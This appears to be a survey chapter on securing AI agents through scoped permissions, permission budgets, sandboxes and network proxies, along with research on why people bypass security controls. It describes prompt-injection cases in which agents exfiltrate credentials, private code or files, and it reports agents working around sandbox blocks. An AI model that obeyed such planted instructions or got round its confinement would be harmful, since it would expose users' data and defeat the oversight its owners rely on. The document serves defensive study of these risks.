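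An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, classifies each policy change. If *P* is the set of calls the current policy allows and *P*′ is the set the new policy would allow, the change is a narrowing when *P*′ ⊆ *P*, so the solver looks for a call in *P*′ that is not in *P*. The solver doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't use a prompt to make it misclassify a change. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set of allowed calls can't grow unless someone approves the expansion.

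Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. They report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

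These results are encouraging evidence about the language model, GPT-4o, but they don't test the formal guarantee. In the main tests the approver accepted every expansion, a worst case that Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's classification therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rate depended on the model writing narrow policies and seldom proposing harmful additions. The AgentDojo setup also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools throughout, so it mainly tested control over actions that change or send something.

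Shi and colleagues compared other ways to handle expansions. Refusing them all gave the lowest attack rate of any automatic setting, but in the example it would stop the agent as soon as it had opened Alice's email. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions, so they conclude that the burden of approval is low, which is probably true for short tasks. At that rate, an agent that updated its policy after each of 200 calls would produce about twelve requests, and an approver would need to understand the task to judge them.

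### PAuth: authorising one operation

Progent's rules can restrict arguments, but a language model has to keep rewriting the rules as the agent works. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact permitted operation from the user's request. It distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth scope covers only the operator, so it doesn't restrict the amount or the recipient.

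Finer scopes don't solve this, because the right value may not exist when the user gives permission. One of their examples is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit-card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance exceeds $1,000. Nobody can write the amount into a token before the agent has looked it up. Their system, PAuth, handles the request as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and both companies' servers receive it.
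2. A language model on Chase's server translates the text into restricted program code. Ordinary software then extracts the one call that Chase should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Here it is a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four, provided that the balance exceeds 1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records how Citi produced the number.
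4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and compares the amount and recipient with the request.

If the agent asks for $301, or for $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user. The agent can't alter the balance because it can't forge Citi's signature. The model that writes the code receives only the request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious web page can't reach it.

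Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from those tasks. They wrote these calls by changing amounts or recipients, using tools the task didn't need, or skipping a condition such as the minimum balance. They report that PAuth blocked all 634, but "blocked" means that the system asks the user for approval, so a user who approves without reading could still let such a call through.

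All 100 tasks ran without a prompt when the request spelled out every detail, but only 71 did in their original wording. The other 29 requests left something out or referred to information elsewhere. One asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in someone's message. The rewritten version gave her name, email address and two channels. The original wording seems closer to how people ask for things, so 71 is probably a better guide to everyday use.

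An agent can fill in the missing details and show the user a revised request with the additions highlighted. But PAuth treats the agent as untrusted, so the user has to catch any wrong additions. Sharma and colleagues accept this and assume that the user carefully reviews every request. They also assume that the request is unambiguous, that the server's model translates it correctly, and that the services are willing to run such a model and read the request. In their tests, the translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task.

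PAuth suits payments and bookings better than open-ended work. The slice for "fix the failing build" can't specify the corrected code, because the agent has to invent it. PAuth treats anything a language model would have to produce as a value that no real argument can match, so each edit would trigger a permission prompt.

### PRISM: learning roles by taking tools away

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate *p*(*M*, τ) by experiment. They run an agent in a test environment that they can reset, take away some of its tools and see whether it still completes the task. The necessity of tool *t*, when the agent also has the set of tools *S*, is

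Pr(success with *S* and *t*) − Pr(success with *S* but not *t*).

One example is an assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, that has to find the cause of a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.05 without the tool for reading cloud files and to 0.08 without the tool for creating issues. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, even though the assistant had used it to search the logs in 31 per cent of runs. Without it, the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud storage. An administrator who granted permissions according to past use would have kept the command line.

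Testing every combination would take too long, so PRISM trains a model on 512 runs per benchmark to predict the results of the rest. It then groups similar tasks into roles, each with a fixed set of tools, and a separate program assigns each new task to a role based on its description. When the assignment is uncertain, PRISM grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and prompts the user about the others. This happened in 6.8 per cent of sessions.

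Across 325 tasks from three benchmarks, agents had an average of 9.9 tools under PRISM and 45.7 with full access. They completed 78.2 per cent of the tasks under PRISM and 79.4 per cent with full access, a difference that was not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also ran 486 injection cases from AgentDojo. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2 per cent of these cases with full access, 20.5 per cent with Progent and 6.1 per cent with PRISM.

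| System | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate work | When the user has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo (39.9% without Progent) and 3.9% on ASB (70.3% without it) | About as many tasks completed | 6% of policy updates |
| PAuth | Caught 634 of 634 off-task calls | 100 of 100 fully specified tasks ran without a prompt | 29 of 100 tasks in their original wording |
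| PRISM | High-risk actions fell from 58.2% to 6.1% of injection cases | 78.2% of tasks completed, against 79.4% | 6.8% of sessions |

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests measured different things. Progent's two results on AgentDojo, 1.0 and 20.5 per cent, show how much the set-up matters. Shi and colleagues had a model generate policies for each task and counted successful attacks. Luo and colleagues wrote policy templates for each class of task, averaged the results over four agent models and counted any high-risk action. They were also testing Progent as a competitor to their own system.

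PRISM has weaknesses. Its predictions were right 88.7 per cent of the time when only one or two tools were missing, but 81.4 per cent when most were missing, as they are in its roles. The experiments used models from 2024 in simulated environments, where tools return a narrower range of results than real ones do. Luo and colleagues expect success to fall and confirmation requests to rise if users bring new kinds of task. PRISM also grants whole tools, so a role that includes file editing doesn't limit which files the agent can edit.

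Luo and colleagues also found that the number of tools is a poor guide to the danger. They measure blast radius as the share of high-risk tools an attacker can reach from the worst starting point. PRISM reduced it from 100 to 15.9 per cent. When they removed the part of PRISM that accounts for how an attacker might move between tools, the blast radius rose to 27.3 per cent, while task success hardly changed.

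### Permissions that are dangerous together

The GitHub attack relied on one agent having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against giving any one agent all three, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Such an agent can receive an attacker's instruction, find something worth stealing and send it out.

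Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. For example, an agent that summarises public issues may either read private code or post its summaries publicly, but not both.

The limit has to cover the whole session because an agent keeps what it has read. Suppose an assistant opens a private file, gives up its permission to read private files and then asks to write to a public repository. It never holds the two permissions at once, but the file's contents are still in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties "sticky", so a session that has involved sensitive data counts as sensitive until the system discards the agent's context.

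This also rules out useful work. The supplier-query assistant, for example, needs all three properties. An agent that has read public issues has the same problem if it needs to move private code into a public repository. Parkinson and colleagues would require either that the owner approve each such use or that a trusted process clean the material for a separate session. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent reads the same material again.

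One way to clean untrusted text is to use two models. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a quarantined model that reads the text and returns specific facts in a strict format, so the model with real authority never receives the original. This makes it much harder for an instruction in the text to reach the second model, but a false bank account number could still fit the format.

The rule also depends on correct labels. An administrator might mark a web-search tool as read-only, overlooking that a search query can carry data to an outside server. The session then has a way to send data out that the system doesn't count. Parkinson and colleagues list reliable labelling as an open research question.

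### Harmless permissions in separate agents

Splitting a job between agents can keep each one within its limits without removing the danger. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that organisations should examine what agents can do through one another. In one example, an agent requests access to a restricted release, and a second agent reads a queue of review evidence and decides whether to authorise it. Neither agent can approve its own access, but the requester can add material to the queue and so influence a decision that benefits it. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss this influence.

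Parisel's method starts with a map of possible influence. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps the arrow only if the agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. For two resources whose smallest shared unit is *D* levels below the top of the organisation chart, the distance is

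*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *F* is between 1 and 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In the example, finance and engineering belong to the same division one level down, so *D* = 1. With *F* = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Two resources within the same financial-controls unit are only 1.75 × 1/128 apart, or about 0.014. The example sets the threshold at the distance between finance and engineering.

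An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The analysis flags cases where an agent can influence another agent that controls its access, and chains connecting parts of the organisation that policy is meant to keep separate.

The method is deliberately cautious, so an arrow means only that one agent could influence another, not that it has ever controlled it. If all of a company's agents share a messaging system, the list of warnings could be very long, and raising the threshold to shorten it might hide the important ones. Parisel gives a worked example but doesn't test the method on a real organisation, so we don't know how many of the flagged combinations would matter in practice.

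### Borrowing authority under a budget

Just-in-time elevation means giving an agent extra authority only when it needs it and only for a limited time. Products for managing administrators' access already grant access this way, automatically or with approval, depending on the role or the sensitivity of the resource. MCP similarly recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more as needed. GitHub can issue an app a token that lasts one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions.

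A permission's time limit matters as much as the initial check. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorisation of each call from least privilege over the whole life of a grant. An assistant given write access to fix a build may have permission for every call it makes and still hold that access long after the build is fixed.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate version called elastic least privilege. The agent always has a small *baseline* of authority. Its owner sets an *envelope*, the most authority the agent can obtain without a policy change, and the organisation's security staff set a *ceiling*, which rules out certain combinations of permissions for every agent. The agent gets any authority above the baseline as a *lease*, which expires and uses up part of a *budget* that refills over time. Software outside the model issues the credentials and enforces these limits.

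How much of the budget a request uses depends on how powerful the permission is and how close the session is to a forbidden combination of properties. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, such as changing settings or other people's access. They multiply the total weight by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, which involves three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 for a session with one property (φ = 1/3) and 3 for a session with two (φ = 2/3). A third property would make φ equal to 1 and the multiplier infinite, so the system refuses the request whatever the budget.

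Leases are shorter for more powerful permissions. With the suggested settings, a read lease lasts at most 60 minutes and a write lease at most 20. The same formula limits an administration lease to less than seven minutes. Each request also temporarily raises the price of later ones, so the price climbs quickly during a sudden burst.

In a worked example, the user asks an assistant to fix a failing build in a public repository. The assistant can already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so the charge for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outward channel, and the charge for read and write access together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An assistant that accounts for these charges reads for six minutes to find the fault, then requests write access for another six and gives it back. It uses 93 units, including a small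 surcharge for the repeated request. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

Then an issue in another public repository instructs the assistant to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth, the price has reached 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't cover a ninth. The system combines the ninth request with the 21 that follow and shows the owner a single request for 22 private repositories, made while the assistant was supposed to be summarising issues. When the budget runs out, the assistant loses access to the eight it had, after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish the code, including one made after it has lost that access.

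The budget limits how much extra authority the agent can hold over time. If *e* is the total weight of its extra permissions at a given moment, then over any period

∫ *e* d*t* ≤ starting budget + refill + any additions the owner approves.

In the example, an agent with 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute could have at most 900 weighted permission-minutes in an hour without further approval, even if an attacker controlled it completely. This limits exposure, but not necessarily harm, because copying a secret takes only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one. The limit also fails if the agent has another route to the same resources, such as an old token stored in a tool server.

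Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has evaluated. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and produced the example with a short simulation. They don't know whether agents would respond to the prices, which matters because agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need. If agents ignored the prices, the ceiling and the spending limit would still apply, but the savings in the build example would disappear.

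The budget would also be hard to set. If it is too small, ordinary work keeps stopping while the owner considers requests, and an attacker can cause the same interruption by using it up. A large budget does little to restrain a hijacked agent. When an agent keeps needing the same extra permission, the system would suggest that the owner add it to the baseline. That would reduce requests, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that many individually reasonable additions could leave the agent with too much authority again.

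## Confining agents with sandboxes and network limits

Limiting which tools an agent can call gives little protection when one of the tools is a command line. For example, if a coding agent can run a project's tests, those tests are programs that by default can read any file the user can read and connect to any address on the internet. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, limits which files and network addresses a program and any other programs it starts can reach.

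Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, distinguishes this kind of confinement from permission checks. A permission check decides whether an action runs, sometimes by asking the user. Confinement limits what the action can reach once it is running. If a user approves a build script without noticing a line that uploads her private keys, a sandbox without network access still blocks the upload, whether the agent wrote the line because it misread the task or an attacker planted it.

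This protection lasts only while the boundary stays in place. Claude Code, for example, lets users widen the boundary or run individual commands outside it, and safety then depends on the user's judgement again.

### File boundaries, network limits and credentials

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's built-in sandbox can by default write only to the user's working folder and its subfolders, but they can read nearly everything on the computer. The operating system enforces these rules, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) are not sandboxed unless the user runs all of Claude Code in a sandbox.

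Configuration files inside the working folder also need protection, because they can contain commands that another program later runs without a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls: limits on outgoing network traffic, no writes outside the working folder, and no writes to configuration files wherever they are. It recommends blocking reads outside the working folder but doesn't make this mandatory.

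The sandbox removes the program's direct network connection, so traffic can leave only through a proxy server outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination against a list of approved domains. In Claude Code, a request for a new domain triggers an approval prompt, unless an administrator has chosen to block such requests automatically.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out its user's login keys for other machines. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

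Credentials can stay outside the agent's sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds only a limited credential for a proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks that the code is going to the right branch and then attaches the real token. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a similar proxy that developers can program to add a secret key to requests to other services. A hijacked agent can't leak a key it doesn't hold, but it can still misuse the access if the proxy adds the key to a harmful request.

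OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes another arrangement in the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets to install what the project needs. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares the designs behind three products that use its Claude language models.

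The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated environment for running programs. The container disappears when the session ends. The agent can't reach the user's computer, so it can't do much damage there, but it also can't work on the user's local projects. Anthropic's main concern with this design is protecting its own servers and keeping customers separate from one another.

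Claude Code runs on the user's machine because it needs the user's files and tools. At launch, it could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, and users approved about 93 per cent of prompts. Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox described above. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so an injected instruction or a careless approval can still lead that process to run a command unconfined.

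Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may never have used a command line. Anthropic didn't expect them to judge whether a command was safe, so it put the agent in a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Each shared folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

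| Design | Blast radius | Running cost | Reliance on the user's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container (claude.ai) | The container on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | None |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | The user's working folder | Very little delay | Must understand commands |
| Full virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The folders the user shares | Starting a whole virtual machine | None |

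These are Anthropic's own assessments, and two of them seem generous. The working folder limits what a sandboxed command in Claude Code can change, but by default the command can read far more than that folder. Cowork users don't have to understand commands, but they choose which folders to share and which outside services to connect. Someone who shares a folder containing all her documents gives the agent a large blast radius, however strong the virtual machine is.

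### OpenAI's Codex and other coding agents

The version of Codex that runs on a user's computer resembles Claude Code's sandboxed mode. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, commands can by default write to the working folder and read most of the computer, but they can't use the network. Compilers and build tools need files from many places, so limiting reads to the project would break a lot of ordinary work. But commands may also be able to read files containing passwords or keys. Without network access, they can't upload what they read or download software the project needs.

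OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could still do harm within these limits. For example, it could alter a tool in the project folder that the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox.

A virtual machine would separate the agent from the user's computer more completely, but developers of coding agents have mostly found it inconvenient. OpenAI says that many developers have customised their laptops and would have to reproduce that set-up in the virtual machine. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, rejected virtual machines on macOS because they started too slowly and used too much memory. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter sandbox for Linux, notes that start-up time becomes noticeable when an agent runs many short commands.

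On Windows, even the lighter kind of sandbox was hard to build. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025, so users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or choose Full Access, which removed both approvals and restrictions. OpenAI's first prototype didn't need administrator rights, but it blocked the network through settings that a program could ignore. The redesigned version runs commands under separate Windows accounts and blocks one of those accounts from the network with a firewall rule. This is much harder to evade, but setting it up requires administrator rights.

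Coding agents still differ widely in how much confinement they offer. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven of them and judged that Codex had invested most seriously in sandboxing. As of July 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was optional and Mistral Vibe had none. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's command line and web requests by default.

### The 84 per cent fall in approval prompts

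When Anthropic introduced the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing had reduced approval prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. Most of the reduction occurred because the new rules let commands that stay inside the sandbox run without approval.

Anthropic says that the sandbox reduces prompts "safely", but the figure doesn't measure safety. A setting that approved everything would reduce prompts by 100 per cent. To show an improvement in safety, Anthropic would need to compare how often agents caused harm, or how much, with and without the sandbox. Data on whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully would also help. They might, since there are fewer prompts and each concerns an action outside the boundary, but someone in the habit of clicking "approve" may keep doing so.

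The figure also comes from Anthropic's own staff, who probably know the tool better than most customers do. Haugland and colleagues report a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different things in different products, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. About a third of requests on the platforms Cursor supports ran in the sandbox.

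### A phishing test that succeeded 24 times out of 25

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an employee could be tricked into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. The researcher emailed the employee a prompt to paste into the agent, disguised as an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of the prompt described a routine task, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

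The 96 per cent success rate applies only to the one prompt tested, once somebody had pasted it in. It doesn't measure how often phishing attacks on agents succeed overall.

Anthropic's defences within the model are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had typed the instruction, so Claude had no conflicting request to compare it with. The instruction would also have passed identity checks. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

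Only the environment could have stopped the attack at that stage. Without access to the credentials, the agent would have had nothing to send, and blocking the outside address would have kept the credentials on the machine. Neither defence requires recognising the request as malicious.

Claude Code's default sandbox settings might not have been enough, though. They let commands read most of the computer, and they let the user approve connections to unfamiliar domains. An employee who had already agreed to run the prompt might well have approved the connection too. Rules imposed by an administrator would be more reliable. OpenAI (2026) uses such rules to prevent its own staff from switching Codex to full access. But an unfamiliar domain still triggers a request for approval unless OpenAI has specifically blocked it.

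### Data leaving through an approved domain

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the network proxy allowed traffic to them. An outside security researcher showed that an attacker could use this access to steal files. A malicious document in the shared folder instructed Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

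The sandbox had enforced its rule correctly, but the rule covered only where the data was going, not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now describes approving a domain as granting every function the domain offers. It fixed the problem by adding a second check inside the virtual machine. This check accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's credentials.

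The same problem can arise with any service that accepts uploads. Anthropic's documentation warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out. Claude Code's standard proxy also relies on the site name a program requests and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise where it is connecting. An organisation can install a proxy that decrypts and examines the traffic, but it then has another system to set up and maintain.

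### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let a project's contents take effect before the user answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, and those settings could make it run a command. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project only to review it could therefore run the stranger's code without agreeing to anything.

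Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. Even a strong boundary doesn't help if the program acts on untrusted files before the boundary exists.

Anthropic reports that the established isolation tools in its products have held up well, while the parts it built itself have failed, including the proxy that let files out of Cowork. This is only one company's experience, but it is a reason to be cautious about new sandboxes with a lot of custom code.

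### Why people loosen the limits

Sandboxes often interfere with legitimate work. On some versions of Linux, a developer must install two packages and change a system security policy to use Claude Code's sandbox. Many command-line tools then need access to particular websites, and some need to write outside the project. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, and the documentation suggests running it outside. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it without the sandbox. Administrators can turn this option off, but then the developer needs another way to do the work.

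Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much restrictions cost the agents themselves. They tested 12 combinations of a model and its agent software on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each task under three levels of restriction:

1. The agent had full administrator rights, could write anywhere and could use the whole internet.
2. The agent ran under an ordinary user account but kept its file and network access.
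3. The agent had no way to gain administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only approved domains, most of them on a fixed list of 205 used by developers.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5 per cent without restrictions, 66.9 per cent under an ordinary account and 65.1 per cent under the strictest policy. Most of the drop therefore occurred when the agents lost administrator rights.

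The effects varied widely between agents. Across all 89 tasks, the strictest policy reduced Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 18.3 percentage points, while Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points but cost 167.3 per cent more to run. A third of attempts under this policy hit at least one block, usually on the network, but the agents seldom gave up. Davidovich and colleagues found that, in 200 restricted runs of two tasks, the typical cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent worked around the blocked step, for example by building a missing tool from its source code.

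Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable, because Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell the agents about the restrictions. At Cursor, Haugland and colleagues noticed agents repeating the same blocked command without asking for more access. When they changed the error messages to name the restriction that blocked the command, the agents recovered much better. Davidovich and colleagues also measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how many attacks they would have prevented, so the results can't show whether the protection was worth it.

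If the Claude Code sandbox can't start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. GitLab, a platform where teams store and build software, does something similar with its own agents. The job continues unprotected, and the warning goes into a log that the user may never open. Both products have a setting that stops the work instead. It makes the protection more reliable, but administrators may be tempted to leave it off because turning it on means dealing with every developer whose sandbox won't start.

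Anthropic faced the same choice with Cowork. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and kept only the code the agent runs in there, so the agent can still respond and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines that code. It also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because updates kept breaking them, and left administrators to decide which ones to trust.

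Isolation can also conflict with an organisation's other defences. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. This software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running, but not what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, though it accepts that this is no substitute for live monitoring. Codex runs commands directly on the user's computer, where security software can monitor them, and OpenAI uses the agent's logs to help explain the alerts. A company that requires live monitoring may therefore have to either reject Cowork, the more isolated product, or run it without that monitoring.

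## Why people work around security controls

A developer who lets an agent run a command outside its sandbox usually wants to finish a build, and she may know what protection she is giving up. Researchers have studied similar decisions since the 1990s, mostly among people dealing with passwords, browser warnings and hospital computers. These studies predate today's AI agents, so applying them to agents takes some inference. But the people studied were in much the same situation, with a control interrupting work that somebody was waiting for and a quicker way to do it.

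### Passwords that people can't remember

In 1999 Adams and Sasse challenged the common view that people break password rules because they are careless. They collected 139 questionnaire responses, about half of them from employees of a technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. Half used passwords that shared an element, such as the same name followed by a different number.

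One employee said he wrote down his password because he had to change it every month, and another complained that constant changes led to passwords an attacker could guess in seconds. Adams and Sasse concluded that forcing frequent password changes probably made the organisation less secure overall. The technology company also required individual passwords for group work, which encouraged colleagues to share them.

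Inconvenience was only one cause. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) cites Adams and Sasse's finding that low motivation and a poor understanding of the threats lead people to circumvent password policies. One employee thought a stranger was very unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name, apparently unaware that attackers use programs to try long lists of names. At the construction company, where the dangers were easy to see, people took very good care of their own passwords.

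Security staff saw the workarounds as proof that they couldn't trust users, and responded with stricter rules. Those rules took more effort to follow, which led to more workarounds. Administrators could repeat this cycle with AI agents if they respond to careless approvals by adding more approval prompts.

### The compliance budget

Even a reasonable security rule can be too much when added to all the others people have to follow. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their reasons were mainly the drawbacks and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves, and those they perceived for the company. The paper proposed that each person has a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they are willing to put into security.

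If *B* is a worker's budget and *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ are the costs of the security tasks she faces, she will do all of them only while

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*.

According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden a person perceives matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and it builds up across tasks. An approval prompt that takes five seconds to read may therefore fail because of the two logins, the expired password and the blocked attachment that came before it. A security team that tested only the prompt would miss this. Removing an unrelated nuisance, such as a needless password change, could also make people more willing to read prompts.

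Managers can also try to raise the compliance budget. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the point at which people comply depends partly on the organisation's culture, how visible its monitoring is and how consistently it applies sanctions.

The budget is a useful idea but hard to test. Seventeen interviews can't show how large it is or how much of it a prompt uses up. Without a way to measure it, anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by saying the budget had run out. But a worker might ignore a prompt first thing in the morning, with her budget untouched, because she thinks the prompt is pointless.

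### When following advice costs more than the attack

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that people often have good economic reasons to reject security advice. Suppose that following a piece of advice costs a user *c* in effort each year and lowers her yearly chance of an attack by Δ*p*, and that an attack would cost her *H*. The advice is worth following only if

*c* < Δ*p* × *H*.

In one of his examples, an attack affects 1 per cent of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Advice that prevented every such attack would save the average user six minutes a year, so it would waste time overall if following it took more than about one second a day.

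The time users would spend following advice on phishing is worth far more than the direct losses it could prevent. Herley puts those losses in the United States at $60 million a year. Divided among about 180 million adults online, that is 33 cents each, or less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage. If each of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the lost time would be worth $15.9 billion a year, valued at twice the minimum wage.

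Security experts tend to describe the worst-case harm rather than the average harm users experience. Herley uses an estimate that 0.37 per cent of people fall for phishing in a year. At that rate, a victim loses about 270 times the average loss per user, so an accurate warning about what happens to victims will seem exaggerated to nearly everyone else.

The same calculation shows why a worker might have good reason to click through approval prompts that her employer should want her to read. Suppose, for illustration, that she gets 40 prompts a day and needs 15 seconds to judge each one properly. Over 220 working days, that takes almost 37 hours. If an incident would take up 100 hours of her time, reading carefully saves her time only if it lowers her yearly chance of an incident by at least 37 percentage points. If the incident would do her employer harm equivalent to 10,000 hours, a reduction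 of 0.37 points is enough to justify the reading time.

Herley accepts that most security advice has some benefit but argues that the benefit is too small to justify the effort. However, his figures count only the losses that occurred with existing protections in place. For example, he found no evidence that certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity, had ever saved anyone from harm. But he also notes that phishing sites almost never use certificates, because attackers would rather do without one than risk triggering a warning. The warnings may therefore prevent attacks that never appear in his figures.

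Average losses are also a poor guide when a single incident could do enormous damage. Few people have had an agent delete their company's main database, so they can't judge from experience how much care that risk deserves.

### Shadow security

People who reject an official control often replace it with their own. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. It defines "shadow security" as the measures that security-conscious employees devise when they believe they can't follow the official policy.

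All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 had found that a security mechanism blocked their main work, and 47 said that following the rules slowed it down. Their workarounds included these:

- **Borrowed accounts.** Thirteen people described employees using a colleague's login because IT took too long to set up access. In one case, a new team member got access after about four months, when he was about to leave.
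- **Local copies.** Twelve kept working files on their own computers because the connection to the company network was unreliable.
- **Written passwords.** Thirty-seven wrote down passwords they rarely used, then took some step to protect the list.
- **Unencrypted memory sticks.** One employee had no encrypted stick, so he used an ordinary one and deleted the file afterwards.

In the last example, people take care to delete the file, which reduces the risk, but anyone who finds the stick before then can read it. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that measures like this create a false sense of security, because employees protect against the dangers they understand and may overlook others.

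Managers often helped these practices spread. Fifty-seven participants said they learned about security through discussions with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said managers decided who could have access to data. The three managers in the study had received no security training. Some employees had reported problems through official channels, but eight said nobody seemed to take notice.

The employees in this study volunteered in response to a company newsletter and received about $40 each. The interviewers asked about their experience of security policies but didn't encourage them to confess to breaking rules, so the counts may be too low. The counts also measure only how many people mentioned a practice, not how often it happened or whether it caused harm.

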